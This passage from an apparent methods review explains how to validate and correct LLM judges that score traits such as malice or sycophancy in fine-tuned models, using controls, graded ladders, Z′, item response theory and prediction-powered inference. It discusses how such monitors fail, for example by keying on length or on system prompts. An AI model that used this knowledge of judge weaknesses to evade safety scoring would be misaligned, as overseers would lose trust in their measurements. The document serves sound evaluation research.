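Positives and negatives should also look alike in ways unrelated to the trait. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* found that simple programs using only the surface form of texts could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. One of these, RewardBench, had tried to remove length as a clue by making the preferred answers no longer than the rejected ones, but length remained a clue because shorter answers were now more likely to be the preferred ones. The tester should give the two sets similar length distributions, and can then check how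 well word count alone separates them. If it does as well as the judge, passing the control is poor evidence that the judge detects the trait.

The positives need checking too, because models don't always adopt the persona they are prompted with. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), four people labelled 100 responses from models prompted towards one end of a personality scale, without seeing the intended end or the judge's score. They agreed with the judge on 79% of the responses it had accepted as showing the intended trait, found 15% ambiguous and assigned 6% to the opposite end. If a tester treated all the accepted responses as positives, a perfect judge would appear to miss about a fifth of them.

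### Reading a failed control

A failed control shows that something is wrong but rarely what. The table gives the most likely causes.

| Result | Likely causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Positives and negatives both score low | The judge misses the trait, the model ignored its persona, or the simulated user gave it no opening | Read some positives. If they show the trait, change the rubric or the judge; if not, change the persona or the scenarios |
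| Positives and negatives both score high | The base model already has the trait, or the judge overreacts | Read some negatives. If they show the trait, find another base model; if not, change the rubric or the judge |
| Positives score high and the base model low, but outputs with a different trait also score high | The judge measures something broader than the trait | Have the rubric rule out the other trait explicitly, then retest on new outputs |
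| Positives score lower than negatives | The rubric's scale runs backwards, or the model refused to play the persona | Check the scale and count the refusals |
| The gap disappears when the tester hides the system prompt | The judge was scoring the instructions | Discard the scores from the unblinded run |
| The gap depends on which model plays the user | Some simulated users don't draw out the trait | Choose one that does, and use it for every model in the comparison |
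| A word count separates the controls as well as the judge does | The positives and negatives differ in length | Match the lengths and run the control again |

When readers find the trait in the positives and the judge doesn't, the tester has to decide whether to rewrite the rubric or replace the judge. Huang and colleagues rewrote a rubric in terms of things a judge could count, which reduced disagreement among strong judges by 85% but barely affected a weak one, Qwen2.5-7B. So it makes sense to try a more concrete rubric first, and a stronger judge if that fails.

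### Measuring the separation

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with a tie counting as half. A judge that guesses gets 0.5, and a judge that scores every positive above every negative gets 1. Unlike Bloom's share of conversations scoring 7 or more, it doesn't depend on a cut-off.

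However, AUROC quickly approaches its maximum as the two sets of scores move apart. Suppose both sets are normally distributed, the positives with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 10, and the negatives with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 8. AUROC is then 1.000 to three decimal places. If the positives averaged only 45, it would still be 0.999.

The Z′ factor distinguishes these two cases much better. Zhang, Chung and Oldenburg (1999), in *A simple statistical parameter for use in evaluation and validation*, proposed it for high-throughput drug screening, in which laboratories test large numbers of compounds for activity. It is defined as

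Z′ = 1 − 3(σ₊ + σ₋) / |μ₊ − μ₋|

where μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the positive controls, and μ₋ and σ₋ are those of the negative controls. The formula allows three standard deviations of scatter on each side and asks what fraction of the distance between the means remains clear. In the example, the positives' scatter reaches down to 60 and the negatives' reaches up to 29. The clear band is 31 points wide and the means are 85 points apart, so Z′ is 31/85, or 0.36. If the positives averaged 45, the two ranges would overlap and Z′ would be −0.35.

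ICCB-Longwood, a screening facility at Harvard, recommends a Z′ of at least 0.5 for high-throughput screening and describes anything above 0.9 as excellent. A judge with a Z′ of 0.36 would fail by that standard, but the threshold is only a convention. ICCB-Longwood's *Data Analysis/Informatics* mentions that one family of genetic screens often has a Z′ below 0.5 and has still been productive.

The figure of 0.36 describes single responses. A team that compares fine-tuned models usually compares averages, and the average of 200 independent responses varies much less than a single response. Its standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √200, or about 14, which reduces 10 to 0.71 and 8 to 0.57. The distance between the means is still 85, so

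Z′ = 1 − 3(0.71 + 0.57) / 85 ≈ 0.96.

Both figures are correct. The first is relevant to a team that wants to pick out individual malicious responses, and the second to a team that wants to tell an evil persona from a base model by their average scores. A judge can pass much more easily on the second. With the same standard deviations and 200 responses per model, Z′ would reach 0.5 if the positives averaged just 7.6 points more than the negatives. A judge that gave a flagrantly evil persona an average of 13 out of 100 and the base model 5 would pass, so a tester should report both means alongside Z′.

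The calculation for averages also assumes that the responses are independent. In Grant and colleagues' protocol, the 200 responses are ten answers to each of 20 questions. If all ten answers to a question got the same score, there would in effect be only 20 independent responses, and Z′ would be 0.86.

Z′ for single responses can be low even when the judge is accurate, because a model's responses differ in how strongly they show the trait. In a drug screen, all the wells of one control get the same treatment, so most of the scatter comes from the experiment. If a base model gave malicious answers 5% of the time and a perfect judge scored those 100 and the rest 0, the mean would be 5 as before, but the standard deviation would be 22. With the same positives, Z′ would fall to −0.12. Like a correlation, Z′ depends partly on the sample. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM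 Judges* (2026) makes the same point about reliability coefficients.

A tester can measure how much of the scatter comes from the judge by having it score the same response several times. When Gupta and colleagues had judges score each of 50 transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably. Repeated scoring measures only a judge's inconsistency with itself, which may be a small part of the problem. Huang and colleagues found that the variation between judges was about 15 times as large as the variation between one judge's repeated scores.

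ICCB-Longwood has found that real screens rarely match the quality of pilot runs on controls. Trait comparisons probably have the same problem, because partly affected models tend to give more varied responses than either control. In the comparison by Grant and colleagues, the steering-defended model had a standard error of 2.0. If the 200 responses were independent, this implies a standard deviation of about 28, nearly three times that of the positives in the example.

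## The case for graded trait levels

A judge can separate an evil persona from a base model and still misscore the models that fall between them. Suppose careful readers would place three fine-tuned models at 20, 40 and 60 on a malice scale from 0 to 100. One judge gives the same scores, and another gives 6, 10 and 85. Both judges give the base model 5 and the persona 90, so they do equally well on those controls. But the second judge makes the first two models look almost the same and the last two very different, although the true gaps are equal.

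Supporters of graded controls therefore test the judge on several trait levels between the negative and positive controls. The judge should put the levels in the right order and, ideally, space them correctly. This matters because many fine-tuned models score in the middle of the scale. In the comparison by Grant and colleagues, the steering-defended model averaged 33.3 with a standard deviation of about 28. If every response had scored either 0 or 90, the standard deviation would have been about 43, so many scores must have been intermediate.

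Essay marking provides an example of poor spacing. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared judges with human markers on 977 essays from ENEM, a Brazilian university entrance exam marked from 0 to 1000. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human mark and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. This shrank the gap between the two groups by 278 points, so adding a constant to every score can't correct both groups. Part of the shrinkage may be a statistical artefact, because the essays with the lowest human marks include some decent ones that happened to be marked harshly, and any second marker would tend to score those higher.

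### Three kinds of ladder

A set of outputs at ordered trait levels is a ladder, and each level is a rung. Testers can build one in three ways.

| Ladder | What the tester varies | What the tester knows in advance | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled mixture | The share of positives in a batch | The exact share | How the judge scores a mild response |
| Intensity ladder | The strength of a prompt or a steering vector | The intended order | The spacing, and whether the model followed the instruction |
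| Training ladder | The data or settings used in fine-tuning | The expected order | The spacing, and what else the training changed |

Pooled mixtures are the cheapest. The tester takes existing positives and negatives and makes batches that are 10% positive, 20% positive and so on. The average score then rises in a neat straight line, which looks like good evidence for the judge but is only arithmetic. Suppose a batch has *n* responses, of which a share *p* are positives with an average score of μ₊ and the rest are negatives with an average of μ₋. The scores add up to *pn*μ₊ + (1 − *p*)*n*μ₋. Dividing by *n* gives

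mean score = μ₋ + *p*(μ₊ − μ₋)

which is a straight line in *p*. With averages of 5 and 90, a batch with 10% positives scores 13.5 and a batch with 50% scores 47.5. A judge that could return only those two numbers would produce the same line. No batch contains a mildly malicious response, so the line can't show how the judge would score one. It adds nothing to the two averages at its ends.

The derivation assumes the judge scores each response separately. If the judge instead gave one score to a whole conversation in which three of ten replies were malicious, the result would not have to be linear, and the test would be informative.

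Mixtures can represent one real effect of fine-tuning, where a model is flagrantly malicious now and then but otherwise harmless. They can also help a tester work out how many responses are needed to detect such a change. But they can't represent a model that is mildly malicious most of the time.

### Graded personality prompts

An intensity ladder needs outputs that express a trait mildly, moderately or strongly. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, developed a systematic way to prompt for them. They started with 70 pairs of opposite adjectives that psychologists use to describe the Big Five traits, such as "silent" and "talkative", and expanded the list to 104 pairs. They then added qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to create prompts for nine levels of each trait.

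Twelve models then answered a 300-item personality questionnaire at every level. In 11 of them, the rank correlation between the prompted level and the questionnaire score averaged at least 0.80 across traits. These scores came from the models' own answers, so this part of the study tested the prompts, not a judge.

The researchers also had four models write social media posts under the same prompts, then scored the posts with Apply Magic Sauce, a research tool that estimates personality from text. The rank correlation between the prompted level and the tool's score averaged between 0.68 and 0.82, depending on the model. The weakest correlation was 0.47, for openness in posts by Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model. The correlation for openness was 0.84 in posts by Mixtral, an open-weight model. The same tool scored both sets of posts, so the weak result probably reflects Flan-PaLM's posts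 more than the tool.

In some models, the levels also score close together. On the questionnaire's scale from 1 to 5, the median score could rise by at most 4 points between the lowest and highest prompts. It rose by 3.67 in Flan-PaLM 540B but by only 0.78 in Mistral 7B Instruct, a much smaller model. Nine levels within 0.78 points are on average a tenth of a point apart, so confusing neighbouring levels would be weak evidence against a judge. The rank correlations don't show how close the levels are because they depend only on the order.

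*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a peer-reviewed version of the study in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reused the prompts on other models and gave those models the questionnaire to check that the prompts worked. Testers who reuse graded prompts should also check that they work, but with human readers. Serapio-García and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.67 between questionnaire scores and the personality expressed in the posts, but the same prompts had shaped both. Contreras found almost no such agreement in models without an assigned personality.

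Steering gives finer control than adjectives because the tester can set the steering strength to any number. But that number doesn't measure the trait level, since doubling it doesn't necessarily double the trait. Steering too strongly also makes the text incoherent.

### Life stories from real profiles

Personality questionnaires provide numerical trait levels. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Hrkalovic, 2026) used the results of 290 real people on the HEXACO-60, a questionnaire that measures honesty–humility, emotionality and four other traits from 1 to 5. Most people score far from either extreme, so their profiles require finer distinctions than an evil persona does.

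Claude Opus 4.6 turned each profile into a character description of about 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 then played that character in a 24-question interview about the character's life, which produced a story of roughly 8,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the story and filled in the 60-item questionnaire for its narrator. The recovered scores correlated with the real ones at 0.750 on average, ranging from 0.682 for conscientiousness to 0.825 for extraversion.

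When Sonnet scored the character descriptions directly, the correlation was 0.882. The further loss of 0.132 arose between the description and the final score, either because GPT-4.1 left some of the personality out of the story or because Sonnet missed some of what was there. The choice of storyteller matters. With GPT-5.4 as the scorer, the correlation was 0.738 for GPT-4.1's stories and 0.670 for Sonnet's, although the sample of Sonnet's stories was smaller.

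Wigler and colleagues also checked the stories for superficial cues to personality. No sentence came close to copying a questionnaire item, and word count and sentence length were almost uncorrelated with personality.

However, turning the profiles into descriptions shifted the trait levels somewhat, raising honesty–humility by 0.50 points on average. One likely cause is the models' default character. When three models answered the questionnaire with no assigned personality, all of them scored 5.0 for honesty–humility (human average 3.43) and between 1.0 and 1.3 for emotionality (human average 3.29). A model has to overcome these defaults to portray a dishonest or anxious person. Similarly, if a model trained to be harmless writes examples of graded levels of malice, every level may be milder than its label.

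Since the main results are correlations, the study is good evidence that a model can rank intermediate personalities in text written to express them, but weaker evidence that it can judge how far apart they are. It also provides little evidence about ordinary text. In real interviews, Zhu and colleagues' best correlation was only 0.25, and Wigler and colleagues caution against comparing their result with figures from natural text.

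### Training ladders

A training ladder is the closest of the three to the comparisons that matter, because its rungs are fine-tuned models. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on two sets of malicious answers, one moderate ("Medium") and one intense ("Heavy"). Without any defence, the resulting models had average maliciousness scores of 34.3 and 91.7. The judge ranked them correctly, but its scores are the only measure of the gap, so they can't confirm that the second model is really 57 points more malicious.

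Two levels are very few, but varying the strength of a defence could add more. Grant and colleagues took the model already trained on the Heavy data and trained it further on the same data with steering. The weakest steering removed 8.9 points of malice and the strongest removed 88.4. A tester could order the models by steering strength and check that the judge's malice scores fall as the steering gets stronger. But strong steering changes other things too. In a version of the experiment where every training answer was in capital letters, strong steering largely stopped the model from learning either the malice or the capitals. A judge sensitive to some other side effect of steering could therefore order the models correctly for the wrong reason.

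Checkpoints from a single training run could also provide graded trait levels, but their order is less certain. With inoculation prompting, the evil score rose gradually during training. With steering, it jumped early and then stayed level, so a judge that gave two late checkpoints the same score might be right.

### Order, slope, floor and ceiling

A judge's scores are *monotonic* if they rise with every step up the ladder. With five rungs, a judge that scored at random would get the whole order right once in 120 attempts, so a correct order is evidence in the judge's favor. A single reversal can happen by chance even if the judge is sound. If two rungs are truly three points apart and each average has a standard error of 2.0, as the steering-defended model's did, the averages will be in the wrong order about one time in seven.

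The *slope* is the change in the judge's score for each unit of change in the trait. A judge can be monotonic but have a slope so close to zero that real differences almost disappear from its scores. *Who Drifted* (2026) shows why a slope near zero is worse than a generous judge. It used a stronger judge's scores as the reference for a cheap judge and fitted a line to predict the reference scores from the cheap ones. For helpfulness, the line's slope was close to 1. The cheap judge was informative but slightly generous, and subtracting a constant fixed most of the problem. For verbosity, the line's slope was close to 0, so the cheap scores carried almost no information about the trait and no correction could recover it.

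The slope can also vary along the scale. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a formula from educational testing that makes this precise. The probability that a judge gives a response a score of *k* or higher is

P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β*ₖ*)))

where θ is the true level of the response, β*ₖ* is the level at which the judge becomes as likely as not to give at least *k*, and α controls how sharp the change is. Suppose a judge scores from 1 to 5, α is 2, and the thresholds for scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are at trait levels of 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 9. As the trait rises from 4 to 6, the average score climbs from 1.4 to 3.6. As it rises from 6 to 8, the average goes only from 3.6 to 4.1. The two steps are equal, but the first looks four times as large.

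A *floor* is a range of low trait levels where the judge's score barely changes, and a *ceiling* is the same at high levels. In this example, nearly everything below a trait level of 3 scores about 1. Testing several low trait levels would show where the scores begin to rise.

Fitting the formula to a judge's scores also estimates θ from those scores, so θ may not be the trait that the tester has in mind. To check the spacing between levels, the tester needs human ratings of the levels or some other measure that doesn't depend on the judge. Without one, a graded control can test little more than whether the judge puts the levels in the right order.

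### Dark current and a five-step ladder

The judges in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* either choose the better of two answers or declare a tie. The first experiment used ten tasks with five requirements each. The answers to each task formed a ladder, with each answer meeting every requirement the one below it met and at least one more. The judges saw pairs of answers one to five steps apart, in both orders.

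When the answers were five steps apart, all three judges chose the better one every time. At one step apart, Qwen2.5-14B was still right every time and Qwen2.5-32B was right 94% of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B was right only 61% of the time. A control that used only the extremes would not have shown this difference, which is what supporters of graded controls worry about.

In the null test, all three judges correctly declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary text. But Llama-3.1-8B named a winner on all 80 pairs of blank answers, and pooling the two kinds of pairs would have given it a false preference rate of 67%. Identical text is also an easy test. When two answers met the same requirements in different words, Llama-3.1-8B always named a winner and almost always favored the same position, regardless of which answer was there. Qwen2.5-14B named a winner 99% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B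 26% of the time. Some of these preferences may be legitimate, because nobody had checked that the answers were equally good.

The main experiment used 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a public collection of answers labelled as better or worse. Two judges compared the better answer with an exact copy of itself, and then with a worse answer of similar length. They made both comparisons with a neutral prompt and again with a strict prompt that required a tie unless one answer was materially better.

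The judge passed on the identical pairs if the results showed with statistical confidence that it named a winner less than 5% of the time. It passed on the other pairs if the lower confidence bound for its share of correct choices was at least 75%, with ties counted as failures.

In the null test, both judges declared a tie on all 102 identical pairs under both prompts, which puts the upper bound on their false-preference rate at 2.9%. This test alone would not have revealed that the strict prompt cut Qwen2.5-32B's correct choices from 82.4% to 58.8%, well below the pass mark.

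The strict prompt looks better in the detailed results than in the headline figure. Out of 204 comparisons, Qwen2.5-32B's correct choices fell from 168 to 120, but its wrong choices also fell, from 35 to 16, while its ties rose from 1 to 67. A user who minds errors more than ties might reasonably prefer the strict version. The other judge's score fell less, from 87.3% to 79.4% for Qwen3.6-35B, and its lower bound missed the pass mark by half a percentage point. When the researchers repeated the test with two newer judges, the strict prompt lowered their scores by only 1.0 and 2.5 percentage points, and all four results passed the 75% rule. The large drop seems specific to a particular combination of judge and prompt.

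A judge can also do well overall but badly on one kind of task. In an extension with 485 new tasks, another judge passed both rules under the strict prompt, but on tasks about following precise instructions, its verdicts matched the benchmark's label in only 58 of 154 comparisons.

### What carries over to trait scores

These figures come from comparing the quality of two answers, so they don't apply to trait judges. A judge that scores responses one at a time can't declare a tie, and showing it the same response twice would only test its consistency. The nearest equivalent of an identical pair is two batches of answers from the same model, whose average scores should differ only by chance.

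The lesson about strictness carries over. Suppose a base model scores 5 for malice, and a tester who wants a lower score rewrites the rubric so that anything short of unmistakable malice scores 0. The base model now scores 0 and the evil persona still scores 90, so both ordinary controls look better. But the mildly malicious models have also dropped to 0, which the tester would notice only by running the ladder again with the new rubric. It also makes sense to set separate pass marks for the negatives and the intermediate rungs, and to report them for each trait.

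Counting requirements could also help with spacing the trait levels. For sycophancy, a tester might write conversations in which the user makes five false claims and the assistant endorses between zero and five of them. The number of endorsements would then be certain, regardless of the judge's score. Readers would still have to decide whether the fifth endorsement adds as much sycophancy as the first.

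### Reading the trait from inside the model

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) argue in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* that small changes in the wording of a question can shift a model's trait score considerably. To rely less on text, they propose Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI), which uses the model's internal activations to place its ordinary behaviour between two prompted extremes.

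The model first answers questions under a prompt that promotes the trait, a prompt that suppresses it and a neutral prompt. Averaging the activations under each gives three points, *h*₊, *h*₋ and *h*₀. A text judge scores the answers from the two extremes, which gives averages *s*₊ and *s*₋. The method then works out how far along the line from *h*₋ to *h*₊ the neutral point lies,

*c* = (*h*₀ − *h*₋)·(*h*₊ − *h*₋) / |*h*₊ − *h*₋|²

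and sets the model's score to *s*₋ + *c*(*s*₊ − *s*₋). If the extremes score 10 and 90 and the neutral point lies 40% of the way along, the model scores 42.

PVNI's results vary much less than a judge's scores. Across ten sets of questions, the extraversion of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 58.8 with a standard deviation of 15.3 when a judge scored the answers directly, and 42.9 with a standard deviation of 2.5 under PVNI. For neuroticism in Llama-3-8B, the judge's average was 12.1 and PVNI's was 32.1, and Ma and colleagues had no human ratings to show which was more accurate. They claim that PVNI varies less across prompts, not that its absolute values are correct.

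PVNI still relies partly on a text judge, since GPT-4.1-mini scores both extremes. It also needs access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the neutral point may not lie near the line. The method ignores any distance from the line and moves points beyond either end back to that end.

For comparisons of fine-tuned models, the bigger worry is that PVNI assumes the even spacing that a graded control should test. If the neutral point is 40% of the way along the line, the method takes the trait to be 40% of the way between the extremes. In the supporting theory, trait scores are roughly linear only for small changes in activation, and the error can grow with the square of the distance, but the two extremes are far apart by design. A tester could check the assumption by adding prompts of intermediate strength and having people rate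 the answers.

PVNI also uses separate extremes for each model. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model more malicious under both the neutral and evil prompts, and moves the two points outwards in proportion. Then *c* stays the same. If the judge was already giving the evil extreme nearly 100, that score can't rise either, so PVNI would show no change even though the model had become more malicious.

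## The case for correcting scores instead of certifying the judge

Human labels, prompted controls and graded levels can all help researchers decide whether to trust a judge. Another option is to measure how often the judge is wrong and adjust the result, as epidemiologists can when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends that evaluators of language models accept that judges are biased and "correct for the bias statistically". With this approach, judges don't pass or fail, but a poor one requires more human labels or leaves a wider margin of error.

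### From the observed rate to the true rate

The simplest correction uses yes-or-no verdicts. The tester picks a cut-off, such as a trait score of 50, and flags every response at or above it. People then label a set of responses by whether each shows the trait. Comparing the flags with these labels gives the judge's sensitivity *q*₁, the share of trait-showing responses it flags, and its specificity *q*₀, the share of trait-free responses it leaves unflagged.

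Let θ be the model's true rate, meaning the share of its responses that show the trait. The judge flags a share *q*₁ of those. The other 1 − θ of the responses lack the trait, and the judge wrongly flags 1 − *q*₀ of them. The observed rate *p* is therefore

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

and solving for the true rate gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for disease screening in 1978, and statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

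If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 and it flags 18% of a model's responses, the true rate is (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 10%. In 1,000 responses, the judge flags 90 of the 100 that show the trait and 90 of the 900 that don't, so half of its flags are false alarms. With these error rates, the judge overstates the rate of any trait that appears in fewer than half of the responses and understates the rate of any that appears in more.

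The formula can also give impossible answers. If the same judge flagged only 8% of the responses, the estimate would be −2.5%, which a tester would report as zero. A negative estimate can happen by chance, but it can also mean that the judge raises fewer false alarms on this model than on the labelled set.

### How the judge shrinks a gap

The denominator of the Rogan–Gladen estimator is Youden's *J*, which is zero for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect judge. The equation for the observed rate can be written as *p* = (1 − *q*₀) + *J*θ. If the judge has the same error rates on two models, the term 1 − *q*₀ cancels when the tester subtracts one observed rate from the other, which leaves

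observed gap = *J* × true gap.

With a *J* of 0.8, a true gap of 5 points appears as 4.

In the comparison by Grant and colleagues, 36% of the responses scored 50 or more with inoculation prompting and 30% with steering. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were 0.90 on both models, the corrected rates would be 32.5% and 25%, and the gap would grow from 6 points to 7.5. The evidence for a gap would be no stronger, because the correction divides both the gap and its standard error by 0.8. If the 200 responses per model are treated as independent, the observed gap has a standard error of 4.7 points, so the gap is about 1.3 standard errors from zero both before and after correction.

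If a judge is better than chance and has the same error rates on both models, its raw scores rank the models correctly on average, and correction is useful only for estimating the size of the gap. If the error rates differ between the models, correction can also change which model ranks higher.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends using *J* to choose between judges, because *J* determines how much of the gap between two models remains in the judge's scores. The paper suggests reporting *J* as balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges in the same order. In one of its examples, 83 of 1,000 labelled responses contained a safety violation. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 15% of the other responses, for a *J* of 0.61. Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%, for a *J* of 0.49. Judge B was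 right more often, 90% of the time against 85%, but only because most responses contained no violation.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy picked the judge that best ranked five models in 75.2% of the simulations, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. But they drew each judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the simulated judges were worse than chance. The advantage could be quite different when a team chooses between competent judges.

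*J* also doesn't account for noise. The number of responses a tester needs to detect a small gap is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)/*J*², where *p* is the share of responses the judge flags, and false alarms raise *p*. In the example with 83 violations, judge A has the higher *J*, but a tester would need only about 2% fewer responses with it than with judge B, because judge A flags 19.6% of all responses and judge B flags 11.6%. If only 2% of the responses contained violations, a tester would need about 8% fewer responses with judge B than with judge A, despite judge B's lower *J*. For rare traits, a tester should compare judges on *p*(1 − *p*)/*J*² rather than on *J* alone.

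### Estimating the error rates

So far the error rates have been known exactly. In practice the tester estimates them from labelled responses, and the final interval should include that uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, build such an interval from the variance

Var(θ) = [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²·*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²·*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ] / *J*²

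where *n* is the number of responses with only a judge's verdict, *m*₀ is the number that people labelled trait-free and *m*₁ is the number that people labelled as showing the trait. Judging more responses reduces only the part with *n*. The other two parts come from uncertainty about specificity and sensitivity, and only more human labels can reduce them.

Lee and colleagues tested the interval by simulating a judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, using 1,000 judged responses and 200 labelled ones. Their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever the true rate was. Intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the errors cancelled out.

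The formula also shows which labels are worth collecting. When a trait is rare, (1 − θ)² is close to 1 and θ² is close to 0, so uncertainty about specificity matters far more. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, for example ten responses of each kind, and using the estimated error rates to divide the remaining labels so that

*m*₀/*m*₁ ≈ (1/*p* − 1)·√[(1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)].

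In the example with an observed rate of 18%, the ratio is about 4.6, so a tester with 200 labels would use 164 on trait-free responses and 36 on trait-showing ones. This reduces the standard error due to the labels from 3.4 points with an even split to 2.7 points. A team worried about rare malice would therefore do better here to collect mostly harmless examples rather than mostly malicious ones.

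Lee and colleagues give an example in which the judge flags 30% of the responses, with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9. They say that about 200 labels, split evenly, make the interval shorter than 0.1, or 10 percentage points. That looks optimistic, because their published code gives a length of 0.13 with 100 labels of each kind and reaches 0.10 only with about 180 of each. The interval is this long even though its lower half is cut off, since the corrected estimate in this example is exactly zero.

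### Prediction-powered inference

Trait judges usually return a number, and using a cut-off to turn it into a yes or no loses much of the information. Lee and colleagues extend their correction to several categories by estimating how often the judge gives each score to responses in each true category. This would require estimating 90 rates for a scale from 1 to 10 and 10,100 for a scale from 0 to 100.

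Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a method that avoids this problem. It works with any numerical score and makes no assumptions about how the judge errs. To estimate one model's average trait score, a tester would

1. have the judge score a large number of the model's responses and take the average,
2. have people score a separate random sample of the same model's responses,
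3. have the judge score that sample too, and find out how much higher its scores are than the human ones on average, and
4. subtract this average error from the judge's average in step 1.

Suppose the judge gives 2,000 responses an average malice score of 34. People give another 100 responses an average of 31, and the judge gives those same 100 an average of 35. The judge is 4 points too high on average, so the corrected score is 30. To compare two models, the tester repeats this with the other model's responses and subtracts one corrected score from the other.

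The standard error of each corrected score is

√(*D*²/*m* + *S*²/*n*)

where *D* is the standard deviation of the differences between judge and human scores, *S* is that of the judge's scores, and *m* and *n* are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled responses. If *D* is 12 and *S* is 28, the standard error is 1.4 points. If the human scores also have a standard deviation of 28, the 100 human scores alone would have given 2.8. In this example the judge therefore halves the uncertainty, but it is also a very good judge. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.91 with people, which matches the average that Feng and colleagues found for GPT-4.1-mini on strongly steered responses.

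With a correlation of 0.5, *D* would be 28 and the standard error would be 2.9 points, slightly worse than with no judge. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge an adjustable weight λ. The estimate becomes

human average + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled responses − judge's average on the labelled ones).

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains that the best weight is closely related to the correlation between judge and human scores. For the judge with a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is about 0.48, which lowers the standard error to 2.4 points. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses similar weights to rank several models at once.

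The method can also handle a judge with a compressed or unevenly spaced scale, because people score a sample at whatever levels the model produces. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a judge that gave one of three ratings when true quality was continuous. The corrected intervals still contained the true average about as often as they should as the spacing between ratings became more uneven. The intervals were narrowest when they estimated the average true quality separately for each rating, or fitted a flexible curve, instead of using a single weight.

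### Which correction is more precise

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods for yes-or-no verdicts and proved that PPI++ with the best weight has the smallest variance in large samples, followed by the original prediction-powered method and then Rogan–Gladen. The table applies their formulas to the earlier example, in which the true rate is 10% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. It assumes that people label 200 random responses and that the judge can score as many more as the tester likes.

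| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.2 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 1.7 |

Rogan–Gladen does worse than the 200 labels alone because it uses them only to measure the judge's error rates, not as direct evidence about the model. PPI++ uses both kinds of information and is about as precise as 330 human labels would be.

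Lee and colleagues accept that their method often does worse than human labelling alone. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, the method does better only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. When both are below about 0.85, it never does better. None of the seven judges they tested on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, was accurate enough for the method to beat human labelling. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another collection of human preferences. Many of the traits that worry developers are rare, so Rogan–Gladen will often be the wrong choice for a team that can label a model's own responses.

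The difference in interval width grows quickly as judges get weaker. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, and the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also compared the two methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals for the share of votes won by one model were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++.

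PPI++ was clearly better, but the judges don't seem to have helped much. Ten percent of the votes is only 41 to 49 per pair, which would give an ordinary interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges' estimated *J* ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, so even in theory they could add little. The true win rates were between 45% and 52%, too close to 50% for any of these intervals to show which model people preferred.

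### Random labels or ready-made controls

Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of each model's own responses, but Rogan–Gladen can use a set that the tester has put together with any mixture of positives and negatives. This is an advantage for a tester who already has positive and negative controls.

Suppose half of the labelled set is positive, and the judge again has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. Its misses and false alarms each make up 5% of this set, so they cancel and its average error is zero. Prediction-powered inference would therefore leave the observed 18% as it is, although the true rate is 10%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 10%. Lee and colleagues likewise found that only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased when they fixed a model's true rate at 50% and varied the rate in the labelled set from 25% to 75%.

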